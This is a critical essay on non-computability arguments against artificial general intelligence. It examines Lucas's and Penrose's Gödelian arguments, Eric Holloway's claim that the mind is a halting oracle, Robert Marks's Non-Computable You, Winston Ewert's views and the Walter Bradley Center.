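# Eric Holloway's non-computability argument against AGI, with Lucas, Penrose and the Bradley Center

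## Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

Eric Holloway is a computer engineer who argues that the human mind does something no algorithm can do. If he is right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, is impossible. Holloway studied at Biola University, then took a master's degree in computer science at the Air Force Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer engineering at Baylor University, according to the introduction to his guest post *An Artificial Controversy*. On his author page at Mind Matters, an online magazine, he names the engineer Robert Marks as his doctoral advisor. He was a captain in the US Air Force, served in Afghanistan, and is now a Senior Fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, the part of the Discovery Institute that publishes Mind Matters. His general strategy, which he set out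 in *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024), is to start from the limits that mathematicians have proved for algorithms and argue that anything that exceeds even one of them cannot be an algorithm. In 1961, the philosopher J.R. Lucas published the best-known attempt to show that the mind exceeds one of these limits, and the physicist Roger Penrose reworked it in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

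### Algorithms, proofs and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite set of step-by-step instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. In the 1930s Alan Turing made the idea exact with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and when it stops. Nobody has found an algorithm that a Turing machine could not carry out, given enough time.

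A formal system applies much the same idea to proof. It consists of axioms and mechanical rules of inference, and its theorems are whatever the rules yield from the axioms. A program can print those theorems one after another. Conversely, the logician Solomon Feferman accepts in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that a machine that generates theorems can be recast as a formal system. A result about proofs can therefore be relevant to machines.

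The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no algorithm solves it. Suppose there were a program H that took any program p and any input x, always finished, and correctly output whether p stops on x. Then we could write another program, D, that takes a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong about this case, so no such H can exist. The proof rules out a single program that is right about every case, but not programs that settle a great many cases.

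Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any formal system F strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to build a sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F". Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. A proof of G(F) in F would make G(F) false, but a consistent system of this strength proves no false sentences of that simple form. So G(F) has no proof in F, and since that is what it states, it is true.

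The assumption that F is consistent is necessary because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence. Basic arithmetic proves that G(F) is equivalent to the statement "F is consistent". A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to show that minds are not machines. His argument runs as follows.

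1. A machine has a fixed, finite stock of basic operations and starting assumptions.
2. Anyone can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Every run of the machine then corresponds to a proof, and the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent and covers simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
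4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so this machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model.

One could respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas answers that this produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. One could also add an operator that generates an infinite series of Gödel sentences, but a finite rule must still specify the series, so the enlarged system again has a Gödel sentence outside it. Turing had complained in 1950 that such a victory is over only one machine at a time. Lucas accepts this but denies that it matters. He pictures a game in which the mechanist, who holds that minds are machines, must put forward one definite machine, and Lucas needs to find only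 one thing it cannot do. He does not claim that minds are better than machines overall.

For this reply to work, a person must be able to go on past every rule for adding Gödel sentences, through an unending series of infinite stages that mathematicians label with transfinite ordinals. No algorithm can name all of these ordinals. Lucas (2003) concedes this in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk he first gave in 1996, but says that people will use their ingenuity to invent new names when the old ones run out. This assumes that people have an open-ended ability beyond any rule, which may be true but is close to what he set out to prove.

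Another critic, C.H. Whiteley, applied Lucas's reasoning to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses. If Lucas asserts the sentence, he is inconsistent. If he does not, it is true and he has missed a truth that everyone else can see. Such a blind spot therefore seems to be poor evidence that something is a machine.

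### What Penrose changed

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose kept the argument's structure but based it on Turing's theorem. He also applied it to the whole community of mathematicians, whereas Lucas had considered a single numerate person. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he tried to answer his critics. Hilary Putnam's 1995 review of the book quotes him as promising "a very clear-cut argument for a non-computational ingredient in our conscious thinking".

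The argument assumes a procedure A that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given a program q and an input n, A stops only when it has established that q runs forever on n. The argument also assumes that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong about this. Running A on a program paired with that program's own number is a computation, so it appears in the numbered list of programs as program k. When program k is given its own number as input, A is examining the same computation it is performing. If that computation stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, which would be false. Since A is sound, the computation never stops. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows that the computation never stops, but A never certifies this. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm".

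The qualification leaves two ways out. The mind's algorithm might be unsound, or it might be sound without anyone being able to know it.

Penrose tries to close them with a further argument in the same book. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought it the more interesting of the two and complained that most readers had ignored it. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But if I am F, I can establish only what F′ can prove. This is a contradiction, so the supposition must be false. The argument improves on Lucas's because nobody has to check F from outside.

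The argument now depends on the premise "I know that I am sound". Chalmers argues that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, Penrose has found a reason to doubt that anyone knows they are sound, but he hasn't refuted the idea that the mind is a machine.

### How would anyone know that the system is consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too, so the person has an advantage over the machine only if they know that F is consistent. Lucas saw this difficulty and admitted in 1961 that there is "no absolute proof" of F's consistency.

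Putnam had raised the objection with Lucas in a bar in Princeton before the paper appeared. The objection has two versions of different strength. People may be consistent but unable to establish it, as the second theorem would predict if they were formal systems. Or they may be inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem does not apply to them.

Lucas answers the suggestion that people are inconsistent machines by saying that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people drop a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent system will prove anything, and nobody is willing to assert anything whatever. *Penrose is Wrong*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), gives what looks like a decisive answer. A computer is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but the sentences it prints need not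 be the theorems of a consistent logic, or of any logic. A programmer can easily write a program that contradicts itself on one subject and gives sensible answers on others. Lucas's step from machine to formal system holds for a machine that only derives theorems from axioms, but nobody in AI proposes such a machine as a model of the mind.

To support the claim that we can know we are consistent, Lucas points to Gerhard Gentzen, who proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using principles from outside it. Such proofs are convincing, but a formal system that captured the whole mind would already contain Gentzen's principles, and it is hard to see what it would mean to stand outside that system. Feferman's account of proof theory supports this worry. Logicians verify the consistency of one system by reducing it to the consistency of another that they have better reason to trust, so the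 result is always relative to that other system.

Lucas also recast the argument as a question for the mechanist, who must say whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and fails at once. If the answer is no, there is something the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. The mechanist can also answer "I don't know". Lucas thinks this is evasive, since a mind that is a machine must be some particular machine. That is true, but a mind can be a particular machine without anybody knowing which one or being able to vouch for its consistency.

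Penrose's version has the same problem with soundness. McDermott observes that mathematicians make mistakes, some of which go unnoticed for years. A.B. Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and nobody exposed its flaw until 1890. Penrose separates such correctable errors from "unassailable" conclusions, and claims soundness only for the latter. McDermott argues that "unassailable" can't mean published in a good journal, because journals print errors, or provable in some fixed system, because Gödel's theorem rules out a system that proves every unassailable truth. That leaves only a feeling of certainty, which has misled good mathematicians before. McDermott therefore accepts Penrose's conclusion about knowably sound algorithms but calls it harmless, since AI needs only algorithms "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

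Feferman is a more awkward critic for Penrose, because he too finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible but thinks the Gödelian argument does nothing to support that view. He lists a string of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, though he grants that correcting them would leave Penrose's case much as it was. In one of them, Penrose wrote that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample starts from ordinary arithmetic and adds the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The enlarged system is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Its Gödel sentence is true, but adding it produces a contradiction, because it implies that arithmetic is consistent. A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, so a person who goes on adding Gödel sentences needs to know more than that the starting system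 was consistent.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the mind's formal system, if it has one, may be too complex for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replies that every mathematician in the world could help him, and so could computers. They might well produce the sentence, since writing it down is mechanical once they have the system, but this would not show that the sentence is true. The helpers would also have to know that an enormous printout describes a consistent system, and their general confidence in mathematics is not knowledge about that printout. Putnam later accused Lucas of confusing the two. Lucas denied it and insisted that they are connected.

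### Holloway's version

Holloway had already used Gödel's theorem in March 2020, when he wrote that it shows the mind to be "profoundly beyond the reach of our current theories about reality" (Holloway, 2020). His fullest account of Lucas and Penrose is *Why the Human Mind Cannot Be Reduced to A Mathematical System*, written in April 2025, also for Mind Matters. It states the theorem for "any sufficiently complex mathematical system" but omits the requirement that the system be consistent. A May 2025 article on Holloway's views (Mind Matters, 2025) omits both this requirement and the one that the system contain enough arithmetic. The theorem needs both conditions, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and some weak systems, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, have no unprovable truths.

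Holloway lists three common objections: that the mind has random and inconsistent elements and so can prove its own Gödel sentence; that the mind is too complex for anyone to identify that sentence; and that seeing its truth would be a contradiction, so humans cannot do it. He reports that Penrose takes only the complexity objection seriously, and answers only that one. But the first objection, about inconsistency, is Putnam's, and it is the most serious of all. Because Holloway omits the consistency condition, a reader who doesn't already know it can't tell why.

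Holloway credits Penrose with the answer to the complexity objection. Mathematicians discover things in their own ways, but once one of them has found a truth and explained it, the others can all see it. So if there is an algorithm for mathematical insight, it is the same in everyone, and since it works for everyone, it can be understood. Its Gödel sentence can then be understood too, everyone can see that the sentence is true, and the contradiction follows.

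Agreement among mathematicians needs an explanation. A shared algorithm would provide one, but people can share an algorithm without being able to work out what it is. English speakers agree about which strings of words are sentences, yet no linguist has managed to write down all the rules they follow. Similarly, each step of a proof may be simple to check even though the brain process that checks it is far too complicated to understand in full. And even if everyone understood the Gödel sentence, they could not see that it was true without knowing that the shared algorithm was consistent.

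Holloway also writes that Gödel himself endorsed the conclusion about the mind. This is roughly right about what Gödel believed, but in a 1951 lecture he derived from his theorem only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly did not believe in such problems, but the theorem does not rule them out.

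Holloway's boldest claim in the article is that the world is "fundamentally controlled by a mind", which he infers from physics. He says Penrose demonstrated that two physical systems, tilings and black holes, are undecidable, which would mean that no known physical law could generate them.

A Penrose tiling covers the plane with a few shapes, without gaps, in a pattern that never repeats at regular intervals. The undecidable problem is a different one, which is to decide, given *any* finite set of shapes, whether copies of them can cover the plane. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm solves it, and Leonid Levin, whose theorem about information Holloway uses elsewhere, also credits the undecidable tilings to people other than Penrose. Penrose's shapes are relevant because they rule out one method of solving the problem, which is to search for a repeating block and, in parallel,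 for a patch too big to fill. One search would always succeed if every set of shapes that covers the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, but for shapes like Penrose's, which can't, both searches would run forever.

Undecidability, however, is a property of the whole infinite family of questions. Penrose's own shapes are known to cover the plane, and a short program can draw as much of the tiling as we like by cutting each tile into smaller copies of the same shapes and enlarging the result. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern either, yet computers have calculated trillions of them. In 1974 William Hanf and Dale Myers constructed sets of tiles that cover the infinite plane only in non-computable ways. Penrose's set is not one of these, and even for their sets any finite patch is computable. A floor or a crystal contains only a finite patch.

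The claim about black holes has even less support. Penrose's 1965 theorem gives conditions under which a singularity is unavoidable in general relativity once matter has collapsed far enough. A singularity is where the theory breaks down, which has nothing to do with whether an algorithm can answer some class of questions.

Penrose believes that physics contains something non-computable, and he looks for it in quantum effects inside the brain's cells. But he reached that belief largely from the Gödelian argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so the belief cannot independently support the argument. He also does not hold that a mind runs the world. Lucas, who disagreed with him on this point, called him a materialist who expects a revised physics to account for the mind.

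## Robert Marks's book and the Bradley Center's program

Robert Marks was Holloway's doctoral advisor and directs the Bradley Center, where Holloway is a fellow. His book *Non-Computable You* presents the case against AGI to general readers. In a letter to an engineering society, Marks (2026) wrote that his arguments echo Penrose's and that *The Emperor's New Mind* "influenced me greatly". Unlike Penrose, who starts from a theorem, Marks starts from things like the taste of a lemon, and it is far from clear that Turing's results apply to those.

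### The center

The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence opened in Seattle on July 11, 2018. It is part of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains life and the universe better than undirected processes do. The center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineer who took part in the intelligent design movement. *About the Center* describes its mission as studying AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and Mind Matters presents this view to the public.

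The Bradley Center's mission has a religious premise. The center's 2018 briefing paper, *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI*, traces human exceptionalism to the Judeo-Christian tradition, in which humans alone among physical beings are made in the image of God. On this view, the human intellect differs from that of other creatures in kind as well as in degree. The mission therefore assumes much of what the center's research is meant to show. But an argument about algorithms can be judged without the religious premise, and Penrose reached a similar conclusion about the mind without it.

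The briefing paper rejects the singularity, the idea that computers will soon exceed humans in every area. It calls much of the anxiety about AI "highly speculative", though it predicts that AI will transform society. Its conclusion that human creativity "appears" to be non-computable is more cautious than the position in Marks's later book.

William Dembski was also cautious in *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, his speech for the opening, which Marks read in his absence. Dembski argued that AI had produced only a library of programs for narrow problems, and that it needed a "master algorithm" to match the right program to each new situation. He did not call such an algorithm impossible, but said that nobody had made any progress toward it. That 2018 claim looks much weaker now that a single language model can write code, translate and answer questions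 about law or medicine.

Dembski also cited the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that no algorithm can be a universal problem solver. But most of the problems in that average have no pattern to exploit, and people have no evident advantage on those either. The theorems therefore don't rule out an algorithm as general as people are.

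Marks was still the center's director in January 2026. In 2025 he gave talks based on the book in Bali and at the University of Texas at Dallas. Mind Matters has published Holloway's articles and, in February 2025, released a two-part podcast interview with the programmer Winston Ewert, whose argument differs sharply from Marks's. A sister podcast, ID the Future, re-aired the interview in August 2026. It has also carried Mind Matters episodes such as *Angus Menuge*, in which a philosopher argues that the soul has powers no machine can have.

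### From algorithms to lemons

Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, argues as follows.

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Some things are non-algorithmic, as Turing proved of the halting problem, and no computer can do them.
3. Human experience, understanding and creativity are non-algorithmic.
4. AI will therefore never have them, however fast computers become.

The first two steps are widely accepted, so nearly everything depends on the third.

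Marks's first example is biting into a lemon. You could describe the chemistry of the juice and the mechanics of the bite to a man born without taste or smell, but he still would not know what the lemon tastes like. Marks argues that if you can't convey the experience to him, you can't write software that has it. He says the same of the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist. Philosophers call such experiences qualia.

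The example shows that describing an experience is different from having it. But the man in the example is human and, by Marks's own account, not an algorithm, so his failure to learn the taste from a description can't be a sign of what algorithms lack. Perhaps no computer could ever taste anything, but that claim would need a separate argument about what produces experience.

Turing's theorem is about the halting problem, every case of which has a correct answer. The taste of a lemon is not a set of questions with correct answers, so it is neither computable nor non-computable in Turing's sense. Marks calls it non-computable because nobody can put it into code. His 2026 letter compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians could prove that impossibility because they had defined exactly which moves were allowed and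 what counted as success. Marks can use Turing's definition of the allowed moves, but he has no comparable definition of understanding or creativity.

Many AI researchers expect future programs to have all human traits. Marks calls this the "Software of the Gaps", after the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has yet to explain. He compares people who expect consciousness to emerge from complex code to a boy who digs through a pile of manure because there must be a pony in it. He is right that a promise of future software is not evidence, but the lack of such a program today is little evidence that one is impossible, unless there is reason to think people would have found it by now.

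Marks uses John Searle's Chinese room to argue that computers don't understand what they do. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by looking up the characters in files. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. A common reply is that the whole system of person and files understands, even though the person alone does not. Either way, Searle assumes that a purely mechanical procedure gives good answers in Chinese. His argument therefore can't support Marks's further claim that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians or design engineers, because an AI without understanding could still do their work.

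Marks separates performance from understanding when he discusses common sense, which he says "may be algorithmic". One test of common sense is to identify what "it" refers to in "I can't cut that tree down with that axe. It is too small." He reports that programs had scored above 90 percent on sets of such questions, but says they do so by exploiting correlations between words. He expects that AI may one day simulate common sense without ever understanding why its answers are right, a position that no test score could count against.

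### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote programs in the 1840s for a computer that nobody built. She held that such a machine could not originate anything, only do what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues turned this idea into the Lovelace test. As Marks states it, a program is creative if it does something that neither its programmer nor an expert in the code can explain, and a surprising result is not enough.

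Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo made a move that astonished experts and that its programmers had not anticipated. Marks says AlphaGo fails the test because playing Go is what its programmers trained it to do.

His other example comes from his own research for the US Office of Naval Research. He and Ben Thompson simulated a square room in which predators called "bullies" hunted prey called "dweebs". A program tried thousands of possible rules for the dweebs' behavior to find those that kept the last dweeb alive longest. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies around in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies caught it, another took its place. Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code. Marks was surprised, but he says the program was written to search for the best strategy and did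 only that. The program would have passed the test if the dweebs had started killing bullies, which the code gave them no way to do.

Marks defines the test by whether experts can explain the result, but he fails both programs by a different standard, because they stayed within what their code was written to do. No program could meet that standard, since everything a program does results from its code and inputs.

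The original standard is less one-sided. AlphaGo's programmers wrote the procedure by which it learned, but its skill lies in millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell why it chose a particular move just by reading them. One can still say that it searched for a good move and found one. But a songwriter also searches for a good tune and finds one, and Marks would not accept that as an explanation of the song.

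Marks also writes that creativity is "by definition non-algorithmic", and concludes that AI can never write better and better AI. By this definition computers can't be creative, but people might not be either. His evidence is a series of stories about flashes of genius. Gauss, Kekulé and Tesla all compared their discoveries to lightning. Paul McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent about a month asking people whether they had heard it before. These stories show that people often can't tell where their ideas come from, which we would also expect if the ideas came from an algorithm running in the brain outside awareness. AI also wouldn't need this kind of creativity to improve other AI if a search like the one that found the dweebs' strategy could find the improvements.

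Marks grants that creative work often takes the form of an algorithm once someone has thought of it, as Newton's laws did. Any single finished work is computable, because a short program that prints every possible string of characters will eventually print Schrödinger's equation and the words of "Yesterday". If anything about creativity is non-computable, it must be the ability to tell the good strings from the worthless ones, and nobody has defined "good" exactly enough to prove that this ability is non-computable.

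### What would count as a proof

In *Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport (2022), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, explains what kind of argument Marks would need. He wrote the draft for a planned debate book in which Bringsjord would take the other side, and it defends AI in general rather than replying to Marks.

Rapaport argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical proof can show that something is not computable. Failing to find a program is not enough. The usual method is to assume that a program exists and derive a contradiction, as Turing did for halting. No such proof for any part of human cognition is generally accepted by experts. Lucas's argument is roughly of the right kind, but most logicians reject it. Rapaport concludes that there is no reason to believe AI will fail.

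This conclusion is too strong. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove, and there could be good evidence that some human ability is beyond computers. Rapaport also admits that "cognition" is a vague term, so nobody could prove that it is non-computable without first defining some part of it exactly. His standard would be hard to meet even if he were wrong about AI. Still, Marks says that AI will *never* have these traits, and only a proof could support that claim. If he argued from evidence, as the center's briefing paper does when it appeals to "current indications", he would have to let new AI systems count as evidence against him.

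Rapaport allows one possible exception, conscious experience. He imagines a computer with a pressure sensor that makes its friendly operating system turn curt when a user hits it. The next day it greets the user with a complaint that the blow hurt. Rapaport leaves the reader to decide whether receiving the sensor's signal would amount to feeling pain. He also suggests that qualia may depend on the physical material of a brain or machine and not be an essential part of cognition. In that case, a computer that felt nothing might still solve every problem that people can solve, and it would be AGI even though it lacked something that Marks values.

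### Ewert's different route

Winston Ewert, who also studied with Marks at Baylor, thinks human problem solving may well be an algorithm. In Mind Matters' February interview, *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025), he sets consciousness aside and treats thinking as answering questions. He argues that almost any such question can be turned into a halting problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

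Ewert calls people "partial halting detectors" because they can answer some of these questions but not others. He thinks a very sophisticated algorithm would behave the same way. His evidence includes the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can produce. People have found the answer for very short programs but get stuck as the programs grow longer.

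Ewert nevertheless concludes that AI will never match the human mind. In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in the 2023 collection *Minding the Brain*, he claims that an accurate halting detector can come only from a more powerful one. He infers that people can build only detectors weaker than themselves, and that an AI can't build a better AI. He argues that the human mind must also have come from something more powerful, and that the series must end in an intelligence that is not an algorithm.

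Ewert explains the premise in ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*. He infers from Turing's proof that a detector can't verify itself or anything stronger. He then argues that building a stronger detector requires knowing that the additions are correct, and that anyone who could know this would already be as intelligent as the stronger detector.

The limit on verification is close to Gödel's second theorem, and something like it is true, but it doesn't imply a limit on building. Suppose D is any detector that is right whenever it answers. As in Turing's proof, let C be a program that runs D on C and does the opposite of what D answers. D can't answer correctly, so it never answers, and C runs forever. Now let D′ be a detector that answers "runs forever" for C and otherwise copies D. D′ is right about everything D was right about, and also about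 C. A short program can turn any D into D′, and D could even contain that program and apply it to its own code, so an algorithm can construct a stronger one. D′ is correct as long as D is, whether or not anyone can verify it.

Ewert himself says that any detector can be extended by adding new patterns. One extra case is a trivial gain and does not show that AI could improve itself without limit, but it does refute the premise that Ewert's arguments against AGI, the singularity and the evolution of the mind all depend on. Natural selection, for example, doesn't have to verify a brain to produce it.

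The premise also leaves out time. Suppose people build a program that searches for proofs from axioms they already trust. They could prove anything the program can if they had unlimited time and patience, but in practice it might find proofs that no human would ever reach, and a simple checker could confirm each one. Even if Ewert were right about the theoretical limit, AI could still far outperform the people who built it. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, could not have beaten Lee Sedol themselves but could easily tell whether their program had won.

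Ewert accepts that a singularity would prove him wrong. He says ChatGPT confirms his prediction that AI will keep getting closer to human ability without reaching it. But people who expect AI to overtake humans also expect it to get closer first, so this progress isn't evidence for his view over theirs.

Ewert's account conflicts with Holloway's claim that the mind is not an algorithm, although both men say that people can solve some halting problems and not others. Mind Matters, which publishes both, has blurred the difference. In introducing an excerpt from Ewert, it says that no computer knows when another will halt, "though humans do". Ewert doesn't believe this, and both parts are wrong, since computers can settle many cases and people can't settle them all. Ewert complains that people who think the mind is not an algorithm tend to compare it with existing algorithms, when they need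 to show that it surpasses every possible algorithm, and Holloway's argument must show this too.

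## Holloway's claim that the mind is a halting oracle

Lucas's and Penrose's arguments require a person to know that a certain formal system is consistent, and nobody has shown how a person could know this. Holloway starts from the halting problem instead. A halting oracle is a hypothetical, non-algorithmic device that correctly determines whether any given program will stop. If the mind is a halting oracle, no computer can match it. Holloway's argument therefore rests on an empirical hypothesis, which we can test by giving people programs and seeing how well they judge which ones stop. The test doesn't require anyone to write down the mind's axioms or vouch for them.

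The hypothesis comes from Jonathan Bartlett, a software developer who proposed in a 2014 paper modeling human problem solving with a halting oracle. Bartlett has also argued that computers only derive theorems from axioms, while people seem able to produce new axioms. Holloway took up the model in *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*, a Mind Matters article he adapted from a 2018 blog post. In February 2019 he made a longer case in *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, also for Mind Matters.

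### What a program can always reproduce

In the 2019 article, Holloway first concedes that some program can reproduce everything a person ever visibly does, if only by printing a complete record of it. As far as anyone knows, he writes, the physical world is finite and discrete, so a finite string of symbols can describe anything in it, and a program can print any finite string. This includes the mind's observable effects, which are physical whatever the mind is made of. Holloway calls a program that prints such a record a "regurgence" and says it is no more intelligent than a video recording.

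He therefore asks for compression, meaning a program shorter than the record it produces. Not every string has such a program, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings that could serve as programs. So it is an open question whether human behavior can be compressed. Holloway grants that compressibility seems plausible, and even that it is the best hypothesis until someone disproves it.

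A string can be incompressible and still computable. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, yet a program can print it, and the coin that produced it has no mind. If human behavior turned out to be incompressible, that would show that it contains a lot of information, some of which might come from chance or from the person's surroundings. A program that received the same sensory input as the person wouldn't need to store the information that came from the surroundings.

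Holloway then looks for a way to disprove the hypothesis without checking every possible program. A mathematician can show that 3 + x = 1 has no positive solution without trying all the positive numbers, and Holloway thinks the halting problem allows a similar proof about the mind. He considers three objections.

The first objection is that nothing could be a halting oracle. The biologist S. Joshua Swamidass (2018) called an oracle "a logical impossibility" in an online debate, citing Turing's proof. Holloway replies that an infinite table listing every program, and whether it halts, is logically possible. He is right, because the proof rules out only an algorithm that decides whether any given program halts. Turing himself later used oracles to study problems that no algorithm can solve. When another participant pressed the point in *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, a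 thread on Swamidass's forum, Swamidass explained that he meant only that no ordinary machine could be a halting oracle.

The second objection is that an oracle could solve many problems that people can't. Holloway accepts that people can't solve them all. In *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem* (2021), he recalls thinking as a student that he could tell whether any program halts if he watched it for long enough, then realizing he couldn't. He answers that the mind may be a *partial* halting oracle, which solves only some instances of the halting problem but more than any algorithm could.

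The third objection is that nobody could detect an oracle even if the mind were one. Holloway replies that enough tests could make it as improbable as we like that the mind is not an oracle. He adds that if a mind's possible actions required a program too big for the universe to store, the mind could not be a physical program.

### Partial oracles

The complete table would begin something like this:

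| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Print "hello" and stop | halts |
| Print "hello" again and again | runs forever |
| Look for a number that never "crunches" to four, and stop if there is one | runs forever |
| Look for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis, and stop if there is one | runs forever |
| … | … |

The third program comes from Marks. Crunching a number means spelling out its digits and counting the letters, so 16 becomes "one six" and crunches to 6. Marks notices that repeated crunching always seems to end at four, and he lists this among the conjectures that an oracle could settle. It can also be proved without an oracle, because no digit's name has more than five letters, so any number with two or more digits crunches to a smaller one, and it is easy to check that all ten single digits lead to four.

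No algorithm can fill in the complete table. Holloway points out that if we remove one row, the table is still infinite and undecidable. The same is true if we remove any finite number of rows, because a programmer could put them back by hand. He adds that the table can stay undecidable even if we remove infinitely many rows, which is true for some choices of rows but not others. If we keep only the programs without loops, there are still infinitely many, but they all halt, so an algorithm can recognize them and answer "halts" every time. If we keep only finitely many rows, a program can contain them all.

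All the halting problems that people have ever solved would fit in a finite table, so solving them doesn't show that people have an ability that covers infinitely many cases and that no algorithm can match. A participant in the Swamidass debate joked that a dog is a partial halting oracle too, because it runs less hard after a ball thrown uphill, which it can tell will stop, than after one heading down to the pond. A rolling ball is not a computer program, but the example does show that predicting that some processes will stop takes no special power.

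More tests wouldn't help much, because the testers need to know the right answers. They can confirm that a program halts by running it, but they need a proof to confirm that it runs forever. An algorithm can run the program while searching through every possible proof from the testers' axioms, so it will eventually reach every answer they could confirm. This might take a very long time, but the halting problem sets no time limit. People might try to get further by adding new axioms, but they would have to know that the new axioms were sound, which is the difficulty Lucas and Penrose had.

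Holloway does answer one objection well. A skeptic could write a program that contains a model of you and does the opposite of whatever you predict, so you could never predict it correctly. Holloway replies that the same trick works against a machine with access to the infinite table, although that machine is right about every ordinary program. An oracle can therefore fail the skeptic's test too, though failing it is no evidence that you are an oracle.

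He then argues that no infinite table can exist in physical reality, so if people did outperform every algorithm, they would have to be in contact with "an infinite, non-physical realm". Even this would not necessarily follow. Another participant in the Swamidass debate mentioned that Einstein's equations allow unusual spacetimes in which a computer could in principle do infinitely many steps and report the result. Nobody knows whether our universe contains any, but they would be a possible physical explanation if someone found a real oracle.

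### Programmers as evidence

Holloway's main evidence in 2019 was programming. Good software has to finish its tasks, so programmers must reliably pick programs that halt, and he thinks an oracle would explain how they do it.

A simpler explanation is that programmers write code that obviously halts. A loop that goes through a list of ten names stops after the tenth. Programmers rarely have to judge whether an arbitrary program will halt, and when they do they often get it wrong, which is one reason programs freeze. Algorithms can also prove that some programs halt. In 2006 Microsoft researchers described Terminator, a tool that automatically proved that pieces of driver code would finish.

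Holloway also imagines a lazy inventor who wants the next "Facegramizon", a hit software product, and has a computer try every possible program until one gives the desired result. The search may get stuck on a program that never stops. The computer can avoid this by running all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, but that is very slow. An oracle would speed up the search by discarding the programs that never stop. Holloway infers that we could detect an oracle by its effect on a search.

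Human speed is weak evidence of a halting oracle, because even without the programs that run forever, there would be far too many left to try. Human programmers avoid this search by reusing methods that have worked before, which a computer can do too. Holloway nevertheless claims in *Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?* that an AI with unlimited memory, and the power to freeze the world while it thought, still couldn't match people, because it would never know when the last of the halting programs had stopped. But it wouldn't need to know this. If it ran the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, it would reach any that led to a good decision, and it could act as soon as it recognized one.

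He also observed that nobody had completely automated programming. That was true in 2019, and people still decide what they want software to do, but AI systems now write a great deal of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model played unfamiliar games with access to a code interpreter, it wrote its own tools for each one. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then others for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into a form that a computer can check.

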